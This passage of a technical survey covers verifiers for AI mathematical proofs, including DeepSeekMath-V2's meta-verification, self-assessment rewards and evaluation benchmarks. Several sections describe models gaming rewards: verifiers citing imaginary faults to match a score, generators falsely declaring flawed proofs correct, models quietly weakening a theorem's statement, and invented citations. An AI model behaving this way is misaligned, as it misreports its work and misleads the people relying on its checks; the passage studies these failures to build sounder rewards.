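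Written criticism helps even more with proofs, where a low score for a paragraph doesn't show the reviser whether the fault is, say, a missing case or an unjustified claim. A person or another model can also check whether a stated fault exists, which they can't do with only a score of 0.10. But the verifier has to write hundreds or thousands of tokens per solution.

### Generative verifiers, ThinkPRM and GenPRM

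Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, trained a language model to write an analysis of a solution and then answer "Yes" or "No" to the question of whether it is correct. The score is the probability that the model gives to "Yes". Any single analysis may contain a mistake, so they sampled $K$ analyses $v_1, \dots, v_K$ of a solution $S$ to a question $Q$ and averaged the scores, usually with $K = 32$:

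$$r = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p(\text{Yes} \mid Q, S, v_i)$$

One test problem asks how much Tim saves by replacing a 60-dollar cable package with three streaming services. One service costs 10 dollars, and the other two cost 10 dollars each, less 20% for buying them together. The solution treated 10 dollars as the full price of both discounted services, so it priced the pair at 8 dollars. A verifier that only outputs a score gave this solution 0.999. The generative verifier calculated that the pair costs 16 dollars, and its average score was 0.0015. A reviser could use that correction to get the right answer, 60 − 26 = 34.

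This verifier used no human step labels for grade-school mathematics. Gemini 1.0 Pro, an older Google model, wrote the training analyses and was given a solution that had reached the known answer to compare against. The team kept an analysis if its verdict agreed with the answer check. Using the trained verifier to choose among Gemini's solutions raised accuracy on GSM8K from 73% to 93.4%. The filter is the weak point. A guess between "Yes" and "No" is right half the time, so an analysis with worthless reasoning can get through.

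Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, filtered by step verdicts instead. They had QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model, judge every step of solutions from PRM800K. They kept only analyses whose step verdicts all matched the human labels, stopping when they had 1,000. Their verifier, ThinkPRM, therefore uses about 8,000 human step labels, but only to filter criticism that QwQ wrote.

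The 14-billion-parameter version was better at finding errors on ProcessBench than a score-only verifier built from the same starting model and trained on all 712,000 labels. Much of the gain seems to come from making an ability the models already had more reliable. Before this training, they often got stuck in loops, hit the length limit or solved the problem themselves instead of judging the solution.

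The human labels still mattered. When Khalifa and colleagues filtered on final answers instead of steps, they got 128,000 analyses rather than 65,000, but the verifier trained on the larger set was substantially worse at guiding a search for solutions. They suggest that rollout labels could replace the human ones in the filter, but the experiment used human labels.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) used no human step labels in *GenPRM*, which first circulated in 2025. They used rollouts to label solution steps for 7,500 MATH problems with known answers, passing a step if the success rate after it was at least 0.8 times the rate before it. A larger reasoning model then wrote an analysis of each step and a short Python program to check it, and received the program's output before giving a verdict. Consensus filtering against a model judge removed about 51% of the candidates and left 23,000 examples.

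GenPRM also gives a fairly clean measure of how much writing the analysis helps the verifier itself. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 75.2 on ProcessBench with one analysis per step and 80.5 with eight. A verifier trained on the same examples to answer "Yes" or "No" immediately scored 60.0. Most of the benefit came from reasoning in words. With eight analyses, a version trained and run on written reasoning alone scored 78.8, and one that used only code and its output scored 69.6.

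| Verifier | Human step labels | Other sources of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Generative verifiers, on grade-school problems | none | known final answers |
| ThinkPRM | about 8,000, as a filter | none |
| GenPRM | none | rollouts to known answers, a model judge |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | none | expert grades for whole proofs and for written analyses, later automatic grades |

The filters used for the first three verifiers check only an analysis's verdicts, not its reasons. ThinkPRM's filter would accept an analysis that marks step 1 right and step 2 wrong, even if its reason for rejecting step 2 were "12 × 8 is not 96", which is false. Khalifa and colleagues acknowledge that some spurious analyses may remain in their data. Bad reasons do little harm when the verifier only ranks solutions, but they matter more when a reviser acts on them.

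### Grading whole proofs

Generative verifiers and GenPRM rely on known answers, which many proofs lack, and ThinkPRM relies on step labels, which few people can supply for advanced proofs. DeepSeekMath-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in November 2025, avoids both problems. It probably has the most complete published training cycle for a proof verifier.

Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for contest mathematics. An existing DeepSeek model wrote proofs and refined them over several rounds, because its first attempts tended to be short and full of errors. Mathematical experts then graded each proof in a random sample as a whole:

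- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof;
- 0.5 for a proof with sound overall logic but minor errors or omitted details;
- 0 for a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap.

The paper does not report how many proofs the experts graded.

The verifier reads the problem, the proof and the grading rules. It writes an analysis that goes through the key steps and any faults, and ends with its own score $s'$. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for coming close to the expert's grade $s$:

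$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}}, \qquad R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

The format reward is 1 if the response contains an evaluation and a score in the required form, and 0 otherwise. The reward does not depend on whether the analysis is true, so when a proof deserves 0.5, the verifier gets full reward for any analysis that ends in 0.5, even if every fault it reports is imaginary.

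### Meta-verification

To close this gap, Shao and colleagues had experts grade the verifier's analyses as well. The experts checked whether the reported faults existed and whether they justified the score, again on a scale of 0, 0.5 and 1. The team used these grades to train a second model, the meta-verifier, and then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score:

$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

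For example, suppose the verifier is given this proof that the sum of two odd numbers is even: "Write both numbers as $2k+1$. Their sum is $4k+2 = 2(2k+1)$, which is even." Because the proof uses the same $k$ for both numbers, it covers 3 + 3 but not 3 + 5. Suppose an expert grades it 0.5, since using a second letter would fix it. Here are four analyses the verifier might write, with meta-verifier scores that follow the paper's grading rules.

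| Faults in the analysis | $s'$ | $R_{\text{score}}$ | $R_{\text{meta}}$ | Reward without meta-verification | Reward with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both numbers use the same $k$ (true) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $4k+2$ is not always even (false) | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both of the above | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| None | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The analysis that lists only the false fault has the right format, so $R_{\text{format}} = 1$. Its score equals the expert's, so $R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |0.5 - 0.5| = 1$. The only fault it lists doesn't exist, so $R_{\text{meta}} = 0$, and the total is $1 \times 1 \times 0 = 0$. Without meta-verification, the total would have been 1.

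The analysis that reports no faults gets a perfect score from the meta-verifier, although it missed a real one. This is deliberate, since under the grading rules the meta-verifier treats an analysis that reports no faults as reasonable even if the proof has obvious errors. Only $R_{\text{score}}$ penalises a missed fault, and on a proof whose correct score is 0.5, that penalty is half the reward. Reporting a single possible fault in such a proof therefore raises the verifier's expected reward only if the fault is more likely than not to be real. On a proof whose correct score is 0, the verifier gets no reward for passing it, so it has no such incentive to be lenient.

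After this training, the average quality score of the verifier's analyses on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier predicted the experts' grades as accurately as before. The meta-verifier assigned those quality scores, and the training had rewarded the verifier for raising them. The increase therefore shows that the training improved the measure it rewarded, but not that experts would see the same improvement. The unchanged accuracy does rule out the possibility that the verifier raised its scores by no longer reporting faults and passing every proof.

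Other groups have found the same gap between verdicts and reasons. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a benchmark of advanced proofs, scored verifiers first on their verdicts alone, then also on whether their explanations and error locations matched expert annotations. Under the stricter scoring, the average share of invalid proofs that verifiers handled correctly fell by 12.3 percentage points. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) describes the same problem for images, where a verifier rewarded only for its verdict can do well by guessing. Its verifier marks faults with boxes on the image, which a fixed rule can check without a second model. *ScalePRM* also has a model criticise each verification, but then merges the criticism into a corrected verification.

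Meta-verification also brings back something like human process supervision. An expert who grades an analysis has to decide whether its criticisms of particular steps are right. That is less work than reading the proof for errors, but the expert only considers the steps that the verifier flagged.

### Labelling new proofs automatically

To save the experts' time, Shao and colleagues first showed annotators several of the verifier's analyses, so that people could check suggested faults instead of searching from scratch. Then they automated the labelling:

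1. The verifier writes $n$ independent analyses of the proof.
2. For every analysis that reports a fault, the model runs $m$ meta-verification checks. The analysis counts as valid if a majority confirm it.
3. The procedure looks at the analyses that gave the lowest score. If at least $k$ of them are valid, the proof gets that score.
4. If no analysis reports a valid fault, the proof gets 1.
5. In any other case, the team discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

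The paper gives no values for $n$, $m$ and $k$, but a calculation with invented numbers shows their effects. Suppose a proof has a subtle fault that each analysis has a 5% chance of finding, and that the checks always confirm it. On a correct proof, suppose each analysis has a 10% chance of reporting a nonexistent fault, and each check has a 20% chance of wrongly confirming it. With $m = 5$, a majority of the checks will confirm about 6% of these false alarms. Let $k = 2$, and assume that all the analyses and checks are independent and that analyses reporting a fault give the same score.

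| Proof | $n$ | Labelled faulty | Set aside | Labelled correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle fault | 8 | 6% | 28% | 66% |
| Subtle fault | 64 | 84% | 13% | 4% |
| Correct | 8 | under 1% | 4% | 95% |
| Correct | 64 | 5% | 26% | 69% |

The share of faulty proofs that get a perfect label falls from two thirds with 8 analyses to 4% with 64. The extra analyses also produce more false alarms, so the procedure sets aside a quarter of the correct proofs and mislabels another 5%. Without the checks, it would label about 99% of the correct proofs faulty, because 64 analyses would contain six false alarms on average. With a higher $k$, the procedure mislabels fewer correct proofs but sets aside more faulty ones.

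The weakest assumption here is that the analyses are independent. If the verifier can't recognise a certain kind of fault, its chance of finding one is 0, not 5%, and a proof with that fault will pass however many analyses are run. The proof then gets a label of 1, and the next verifier is trained on that label. Meta-verification doesn't prevent this, because it only examines faults that an analysis has reported.

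This procedure did all the labelling in the last two training iterations. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement, but they do not give a rate of agreement. A separate rate for proofs labelled 1 would have been useful, because any faults the procedure missed would be in those proofs.

### Rewarding accurate self-assessment

The team then used the verifier as the reward for training a generator. When they asked the generator to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to declare the proof correct even if the separate verifier easily found flaws. They therefore trained it on both tasks at once. The generator writes a proof $Y$ followed by a self-analysis $Z$ that ends in its own score $s'$. The verifier scores the proof, giving $R_Y = s$, and also checks the self-analysis:

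$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot (0.76\, R_Y + 0.24\, R_Z), \qquad R_Z = (1 - |s' - s|) \cdot R_{\text{meta}}(Z)$$

These are the rewards in six cases, assuming the right format and a meta-verifier that follows its rules.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's self-assessment | $R_Z$ | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, no faults | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5, names the real fault | 1 | 0.62 |
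| 0.5 | 1, no faults | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0, names the real faults | 1 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1, no faults | 0 | 0 |
| 1, because the verifier missed a fault | 0.5, names the real fault | 0.5 | 0.88 |

Improving the proof always raises the reward more than improving the self-assessment could. But for a given proof, an accurate assessment gets a higher reward than a false claim of correctness, by 0.24 on a failed proof and 0.12 on a nearly correct one. Finding the faults and fixing them before finishing gets the highest reward, which is what the team wanted.

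The last case shows the limit of this reward, which compares the generator's assessment with the verifier's score rather than with the truth. If the verifier has missed a fault, the generator earns 0.88 for reporting it and 1.00 for omitting it. Training therefore encourages the generator to report faults the verifier can find and slightly discourages it from reporting the rest.

In each iteration, the team trained the verifier first and then started the generator from the verifier's weights. From the second iteration on, the new verifier started from a model that combined the skills of checking and writing proofs. The final generator can therefore do both, but the verifier and generator share much of their training and probably many weaknesses.

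### Refinement rounds and the 64-proof search

The simplest way to use the finished model is to let it revise its own work. It writes a proof with a self-analysis, then uses both to write a new version that addresses the faults identified in the analysis. It stops when it gives its proof a perfect score or after eight attempts. Each attempt is limited to 128,000 tokens, which is often too few to fix every fault in a hard proof at once.

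Shao and colleagues tested this on 31 problems from the 2024 shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), running 32 separate chains of attempts per problem. The average score of the final proofs rose substantially as they allowed more attempts. The proofs that the generator scored highest were also much better than average.

For the hardest problems, they used a larger search:

1. The model writes 64 proofs of the problem and 64 analyses of each proof, which makes 4,096 analyses.
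2. It ranks the proofs by their average score and keeps the best 64.
3. It pairs each of these with 8 of its analyses, chosen at random but with preference for those that report faults.
4. For every pair, it writes one refined proof, so a round produces 512 new proofs.
5. The new proofs join the pool and the cycle repeats, up to 16 times, until one proof passes all 64 of its analyses.

When one proof is paired with several analyses, different revisions respond to different criticisms, and a mistaken analysis spoils only one revision out of eight. However, the search takes a lot of compute. If every new proof gets 64 analyses, each round needs another 32,768. A numerical score would be enough to rank the proofs, but the revisions depend on the text of the analyses.

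### The results and who graded them

With this search, DeepSeekMath-V2 fully solved 5 of the 6 problems from IMO 2025. On the 2024 Putnam, the main American contest for undergraduates, it solved 11 of 12 problems completely and the other with minor errors, for 118 points out of 120. The best human score that year was 90. It also solved 4 of the 6 problems from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad and earned partial credit on another.

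Some of the paper's figures rest on human grading and others on the system's own judgement.

| Result | Who graded it |
|---|---|
| IMO 2025, China Mathematical Olympiad 2024, Putnam 2024 | mathematical experts, who read the highest-scoring proof for each problem |
| IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems | the team's own experts, following the benchmark's guidelines |
| Comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 in-house problems | the final verifier, by majority vote of 8 analyses |
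| Improvement over successive refinements | the final verifier, by majority vote of 32 analyses |
| Quality of the verifier's analyses, 0.85 to 0.96 | the meta-verifier |

The circularity most affects the comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini, because DeepSeekMath-V2 was trained on rewards from earlier verifiers in the same line and the other two models were not. Part of its lead may come from writing proofs in a style that this family of verifiers scores highly, such as spelling out every small step. The refinement results have a similar weakness, since scores can rise while faults remain if the generator and the verifier both miss them.

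The contest results don't have this problem because people graded the proofs, though not the contests' official graders. The results also test the verifier indirectly, because it picked one proof per problem from a pool of hundreds or more, and a verifier with poor judgement would often have picked a bad one. Shao and colleagues add that the proofs of the fully solved problems passed all 64 analyses, and that for the other problems the generator usually identified the real faults in its proof.

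Still, this covers only 24 problems and the single best proof for each. It gives little indication of how often the verifier passes a flawed proof among ordinary samples, which matters when its scores serve as training rewards. The paper also doesn't include a version of the system trained without meta-verification, so the contest scores can't show how much meta-verification contributed.

### Successors in 2026

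DeepSeek almost immediately applied the method to a general-purpose model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes this model, Speciale, which incorporates techniques from DeepSeekMath-V2 and reached the gold-medal thresholds at IMO 2025 and the China Mathematical Olympiad. Outside groups have found the work harder to repeat. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) call the original pipeline expensive and hard to reproduce, because DeepSeek released neither the training data nor the reward functions and because the pipeline needed human judgements at several stages.

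Their own model has only 4 billion parameters. They first trained it to imitate 7,500 proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2, including wrong ones. For the reinforcement learning that followed, they replaced the trained verifier with a marking scheme for each problem. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the schemes, which list the intermediate results that earn points, common failures that earn none, and deductions. A 20-billion-parameter model then used them to grade proofs from 0 to 7. The finished model scored 40% on IMO-ProofBench in a single attempt and 57% when it could reason for up to 2 million tokens. With a marking scheme, the grader doesn't have to work out what a complete proof needs, but a person or model has to write a scheme for every problem.

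In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Nvidia model on roughly 800,000 examples of writing and verifying proofs, all produced by Speciale. It scored 35 out of 42 on the IMO 2025 problems. One of the paper's authors, a former IMO gold medallist, graded five of the six solutions. The sixth was a geometry proof that used long coordinate calculations. The team thought a person would struggle to verify every intermediate step, so a language model graded it using a reference solution and a marking scheme.

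The closest successor, also from Nvidia, is *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026). The team trained one version of a 550-billion-parameter model on about 415,000 examples written by a newer DeepSeek model. The examples cover every role in the DeepSeekMath-V2 cycle, with 58,543 proofs, 67,971 refinements, 236,360 verifications and 52,016 meta-verifications. They trained another version by reinforcement learning with DeepSeekMath-V2's reward, but weighted the proof score at 1 and the self-assessment at 0, instead of 0.76 and 0.24. The paper doesn't compare the two settings, so it doesn't show whether the self-assessment reward helps. A system that runs separate verifiers, as this one does, probably needs it less.

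This system entered IMO 2026, and the official graders gave it 30 points out of 42, one above the gold-medal cutoff. It got full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two. Its own verifiers put the total at about 32, as did a separate jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 that graded the proofs after the contest. The discrepancy came entirely from the two problems the system failed to solve. Moshkov and colleagues conclude that the models share a blind spot, because the jury would not have repeated one verifier's random errors.

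The verifiers still correctly identified which proofs were complete. The search was set to stop on a problem only when a proof received full marks in all 16 judgements by two versions of the model. It stopped on the four problems that later earned full credit and ran until the deadline on the other two. But the verifiers have also unanimously accepted a wrong proof. In a trial on 30 practice problems, the same rule accepted 25 proofs, and the jury gave 23 of them full marks. One of the other two relied on an invalid symmetry argument, and a counterexample disproved its answer. It had passed all 16 judgements, and it also passed eight more by a third version of the model.

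All three outside projects trained models on the output of DeepSeek models, so they are useful evidence that a verifier's skills transfer to other models. They are weaker evidence that another group could start with its own expert grades, run the whole cycle and get an equally good verifier.

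## Testing whether the verifier finds the real error

Zhang and colleagues' comparison of rollout, model and human labels showed that a verifier can be good at picking correct final answers but bad at finding errors. A verifier-reviser loop depends on finding errors, because the verifier's output determines whether a solution gets revised and where the revision starts.

A test has to count the verifier's false acceptances and false alarms, and check whether it locates the error correctly. If the verifier flags a step after the real error, a reviser that keeps everything before the flagged step will keep the error too. The test set also needs solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, because a verifier that only predicts whether the final answer is correct will accept them.

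### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose a verifier reads 100 solutions, 40 of them correct throughout and 60 with at least one wrong step. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 40 correct solutions | 36 | 4 (false alarms) |
| 60 faulty solutions | 12 (false acceptances) | 48 |

Precision is the share of accepted solutions that are correct, here 36 of 48, or 75%. Recall is the share of correct solutions that the verifier accepts, here 36 of 40, or 90%. F1 combines them in a harmonic mean, which stays closer to the lower of the two:

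$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.90}{0.75 + 0.90} \approx 0.82$$

Work on verifiers often uses the name F1 for a different measure. ProcessBench's F1 is the harmonic mean of accuracy on correct solutions and accuracy on faulty ones, where a faulty solution counts only if the verifier identifies the first wrong step. If the verifier above does so in 36 of the 48 faulty solutions it rejects, its accuracy on all 60 faulty solutions is 60%. Combined with its 90% accuracy on correct solutions, that gives an F1 of 0.72. Some proof studies use a "balanced F1" that ignores the location of the error. The verifier's accuracy on faulty solutions would then be 80%, and its balanced F1 would be 0.85.

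So the same verifier can have an F1 of 0.72, 0.82 or 0.85. Precision also depends on the share of tested solutions that are correct, while accuracy measured separately on correct and faulty solutions does not.

### ProcessBench and PRMBench

ProcessBench, which Chujie Zheng and colleagues published in 2025, is the usual test of whether a verifier can find the first error. Its solutions are to problems from GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) explains that the benchmark's F1 score balances sensitivity to errors against the tendency to flag correct reasoning. A verifier that accepts everything or rejects everything scores 0.

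According to *GPRM* (2026), PRMBench (Song and colleagues, 2025) requires a verifier to find every wrong step in a solution, not just the first, and groups its tests under simplicity, soundness and sensitivity. In the lucky pen solution, a verifier would get full credit on ProcessBench for flagging 96 − 15 = 71, but on a test that asks for every error, it would also have to flag 71 × 2 = 162. The first error is enough for a reviser that rewrites everything after it, but a reviser that repairs steps individually needs the complete list.

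Among the verifiers described so far, GenPRM has the highest average on ProcessBench, at 80.5. Verifiers that only output scores have improved less. The best overall result in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) still came from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which Zhang and colleagues released in 2025. The paper's new method beat it on the MATH part, but a verifier trained on pseudo-labels had a very low F1. The paper concludes that step annotations remain particularly important for this benchmark.

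*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) finds that detecting errors is generally harder than recognising correct solutions. Its verifier, which learned from a language model's own judgements instead of step labels, beat that model's direct judgements by 8 F1 points on GSM8K and 14 on OlympiadBench. The largest gain in catching errors was 15 points, on Omni-MATH.

A verifier that outputs numbers also needs a threshold. *LSR-Ben* counts a step as wrong if its score falls below a cut-off, and takes the first such step as the verifier's answer. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) followed ProcessBench's original procedure and chose each model's threshold to maximise F1 on the benchmark's own GSM8K problems. This somewhat inflates the GSM8K score. It may also hurt a verifier trained on rollouts, because sound steps in olympiad problems get lower scores than sound steps in school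 arithmetic, and the same threshold applies to both.

A developer who used no human labels may have nothing to set the threshold with. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), which trains a verifier on outcomes only, notes a similar problem: held-out training data cannot show which value of one of its settings is best for locating errors.

### How much the prompt changes the result

For proofs, researchers usually test the verifier's decision to accept or reject the whole argument. The result depends heavily on how strict the prompt is. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) tested several prompts on 429 competition proofs that experts had graded from 0 to 7. They counted grades of 6 or 7 as correct and took the majority of five judgements.

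The general prompt, adapted from ProcessBench, tells the model to review each step in turn and stop at the first error. The strict prompt, from an olympiad-solving system, tells it to accept a proof only if every step is rigorously justified, and forbids it from filling any gaps itself.

| Model | Prompt | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | general | 33.4% | 86.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | strict | 75.8% | 55.8% |
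| GPT-OSS-120B | general | 67.7% | 67.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | strict | 95.0% | 26.2% |

Accuracy figures elsewhere in the paper imply that about 22% of these proofs were correct. Out of 100 proofs, Qwen3-30B therefore accepted about 19 correct ones and 38 wrong ones with the general prompt, and about 12 correct ones and 4 wrong ones with the strict prompt. A published precision figure thus applies only to the model and prompt tested, and a developer who changes the prompt's wording has to measure precision again.

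Reinforcement learning made the prompt matter less. Mahdavi and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-30B for agreeing with human verdicts on about 3,000 proofs. On a separate set of 204 contest proofs, its precision with one prompt rose from 22.9% to 54.0%, and recall fell only from almost 100% to 94.6%.

Mahdavi and colleagues then checked whether training had made the verifier better at mathematics or only stricter. For 19 hard problems with whole-number answers, they collected equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers. A verifier that judged by topic or writing style would have a precision of about 50% on this set. After training, the verifier accepted far fewer solutions, with recall falling from 67.4% to 17.2%, but those it accepted were hardly more likely to be right. Precision rose from 60.4% to 62.6%, which is within the noise. The researchers suspect that the verifier had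 learned to notice missing justifications more than false mathematics.

### Shortcuts and wrong labels

A verifier can also score well on a test set by using patterns unrelated to a proof's reasoning. Mahdavi and colleagues showed this on the Open Proof Corpus, a collection of model-written proofs with human verdicts. Their rule called a proof right only if it contained three hyphens in a row and the problem did not contain the word "triangle". It was 65.1% accurate, compared with 61.4% for GPT-4.1. The rule worked because language models often failed at geometry, and OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more correct proofs than the others, used the hyphens to separate sections.

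Errors in the human labels also limit the test. The corpus's human labellers are an estimated 90.4% accurate, and GPT-OSS-120B reached 87.7%. The gap is so small that when a better verifier disagrees with a label, the benchmark can't show which is wrong.

In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) manually reviewed cases in which a verifier rejected a proof that IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 graded olympiad solutions, listed as correct.

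| Verifier | Cases reviewed | Real critical error | Minor error | Baseless objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 20 | 1 | 1 | 18 |

For the three stronger models, at least 45% of the apparent false alarms pointed to a critical error that the graders had missed. Benchmark scores therefore overstate how often strong verifiers raise false alarms. For Qwen3-30B, nearly all the objections were baseless.

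But the review corrects the labels in only one direction. If a grader and a verifier both miss a fault, the benchmark counts the result as a correct acceptance, and nobody checks it again. Labelling mistakes can therefore hide false acceptances as well as inflate the count of false alarms.

### Rejecting a proof if any check fails

Huang and colleagues propose a simple way of catching more errors: run several checks and reject the proof if any of them reports a flaw. They call this pessimistic verification. If each check independently finds a given error with probability $d$ and raises a false alarm on a correct proof with probability $f$, then over $n$ checks

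$$P(\text{catch the error}) = 1-(1-d)^n, \qquad P(\text{false alarm}) = 1-(1-f)^n.$$

With $d = 0.3$, $f = 0.02$ and seven checks, the system catches the error 92% of the time and rejects 13% of correct proofs. A majority vote would catch the error only 13% of the time, which is worse than a single check, because at least four of the seven checks would have to catch it. In the paper's experiments, majority voting made almost no difference, while pessimistic verification kept improving as the number of checks rose.

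Repeating the same check on a long proof is wasteful, so the team also developed a progressive version. It checks the whole proof first, then each half with the full proof still in view, then each quarter. It stops as soon as a check finds an error, so three rounds take at most seven checks, and finding an obvious error takes only one.

The table below shows how this changed GPT-5-mini's results on the full IMO-GradingBench. The single-check figure for wrong proofs is calculated from the other two figures in its row.

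| Method | Correct proofs accepted | Wrong proofs rejected | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 91.7% | about 66% | 0.768 |
| Progressive, up to 7 checks | 85.0% | 81.6% | 0.833 |

The share of wrong proofs accepted fell from about 34% to 18%, while the share of correct proofs rejected rose from 8% to 15%. Some of that rise must come from the wrong labels described above. Weak and strong verifiers accepted similar shares of correct proofs, but the share of wrong proofs they rejected varied widely. The method helped weaker models the most but also caused them to reject the most correct proofs, which fits the finding that their extra objections are mostly baseless.

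The team also tested the method in a loop where Gemini 3 Pro attempted the IMO 2025 problems, and graded the results by hand. The loop scored 13 out of 42 without a verifier, 17 with twelve identical checks of each proof, and 22 with progressive checks, which used fewer tokens than the identical ones. The result comes from a single run on six problems, but it doesn't depend on the benchmark's labels.

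The formula assumes independent checks, so pessimistic verification, like DeepSeekMath-V2's repeated analyses, can't catch a kind of error that the model never detects.

### Checking research proofs step by step

Mahdavi and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B to test a method that splits a proof into steps, judges each one, and accepts the proof only if every step passes. This seems like the closest match to human process supervision. Precision rose from 73.6% to 89.4%, but recall fell from 78.5% to 36.4%, and overall accuracy fell too. Small error rates add up under this rule. If each check wrongly rejects a sound step 5% of the time, only 36% of correct twenty-step proofs will pass.

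Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, tries to avoid this by making it harder to call a step wrong. The verifier rewrites each step $s_i$, which ends in a claim $a_i$, as a longer derivation of the same claim. It must list the statements it takes from the proof itself ($\Gamma_i$), the outside results it needs ($\Sigma_i$) and the trivial background rules ($\mathcal{T}_i$), so that

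$$\Gamma_i \cup \Sigma_i \vdash_{\mathcal{T}_i} a_i,$$

meaning that the claim follows from the first two lists by the background rules. Every step starts as "open". It becomes "verified" when the derivation is complete and each outside result has a proof or a precise source. It becomes "flawed" only if the verifier can show a specific fault, such as a false statement or a misapplied theorem, and then a second check looks for an innocent explanation. The system accepts a proof when every step is verified. It rejects one if it confirms a flaw or makes no progress in five consecutive attempts.

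The test used 21 model-written proofs for FirstProof, a set of research-level problems. Sun relied on expert or community verdicts that 11 were valid and 10 were flawed. A verifier got credit for rejecting a flawed proof only if it also identified a step that was actually wrong. The figures are averages over three trials.

| Method | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Flawed proofs rejected (of 10) | Total correct (of 21) |
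|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 8.3 | 7.7 | 16 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof | 7.3 | 8 | 15.3 |
| Codex 5.4, sentence by sentence | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Strict step-level verification | 8 | 10 | 18 |

The strict method accepted no flawed proofs, but it judged the same total number of proofs correctly as reading sentence by sentence did, because it caught one more flawed proof and rejected one more valid one. With only ten flawed proofs, accepting none is still compatible with a false acceptance rate of up to 26% at 95% confidence, even if we treat the proofs as a random sample.

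The three valid proofs the verifier rejected show how hard it is to define a "real error" in research mathematics. Two of them inverted the diagonal entries of a matrix described in the problem as positive semi-definite. The verifier rejected these two because such a matrix can, by definition, have zeros on its diagonal, which have no inverse. The experts accepted them because specialists assume that the matrices in this setting have positive diagonals and would not write that down.

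Sun also reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly judged all 21 proofs when he told it to find any flaws or nontrivial gaps. He suspects that the model had seen FirstProof material during training, since the problems and expert comments are public. He had discarded runs of the other methods whose logs showed such exposure. If he is right, Gemini's perfect score is weak evidence that it can find errors. The elaborate procedure may be unnecessary if he is wrong, but a public test set can't settle whether he is.

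### What 17 correct proofs out of 17 can show

Problems without published solutions avoid this kind of leakage. In *QED*, An, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran an open-source system of provers and verifiers on 18 research projects from experts who knew of no solutions to them. The system solved five.

Several of QED's checks are meant to catch faults that a step-by-step reading can miss. In earlier experiments, the team saw models change a quantifier or weaken the conclusion and then give a valid proof of the altered statement. Every step of such a proof can be right, so QED compares the claim word by word with the original problem before checking any reasoning. It also looks up each cited theorem, because strong models often invented citations or misstated what a source contained. The verifier receives the finished proof but not the prover's working.

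With GPT-5.5 as the model behind the verifier, QED judged 214 candidate proofs and accepted 17. The experts upheld all 17. If a fraction $q$ of the proofs this verifier accepts are wrong, the chance that 17 independent ones are all right is $(1-q)^{17}$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest $q$ that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/17} \approx 0.16$$

The record is consistent with an error rate of up to about one in six acceptances. The true upper limit is probably higher, because the 17 proofs were not independent. The paper's run records list ten statements proved within a single project on fluid equations, so many of the 17 may share an author, a topic and a style of argument.

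An and colleagues call their result a false-positive rate of 0. That term usually means the share of wrong proofs that a verifier accepts, and calculating it would require knowing how many of the 214 candidates were wrong. The paper reports no expert review of the 197 that the verifier rejected. If all 197 were wrong, the same calculation would cap the share of wrong proofs it accepts at 1.5%. If many were correct, the cap would be higher. Without that review, the verifier's recall is also unknown.

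### Why precision falls when correct solutions are rare

A verifier's precision depends on how often the generator succeeds. Let $p$ be the share of candidates that are correct, $a$ the share of correct candidates that the verifier accepts, and $b$ the share of wrong ones that it accepts. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{ap}{ap + b(1-p)}.$$

Take a verifier that accepts 90% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones, and give it 1,000 candidates.

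| Correct candidates | Correct ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 20% | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% |

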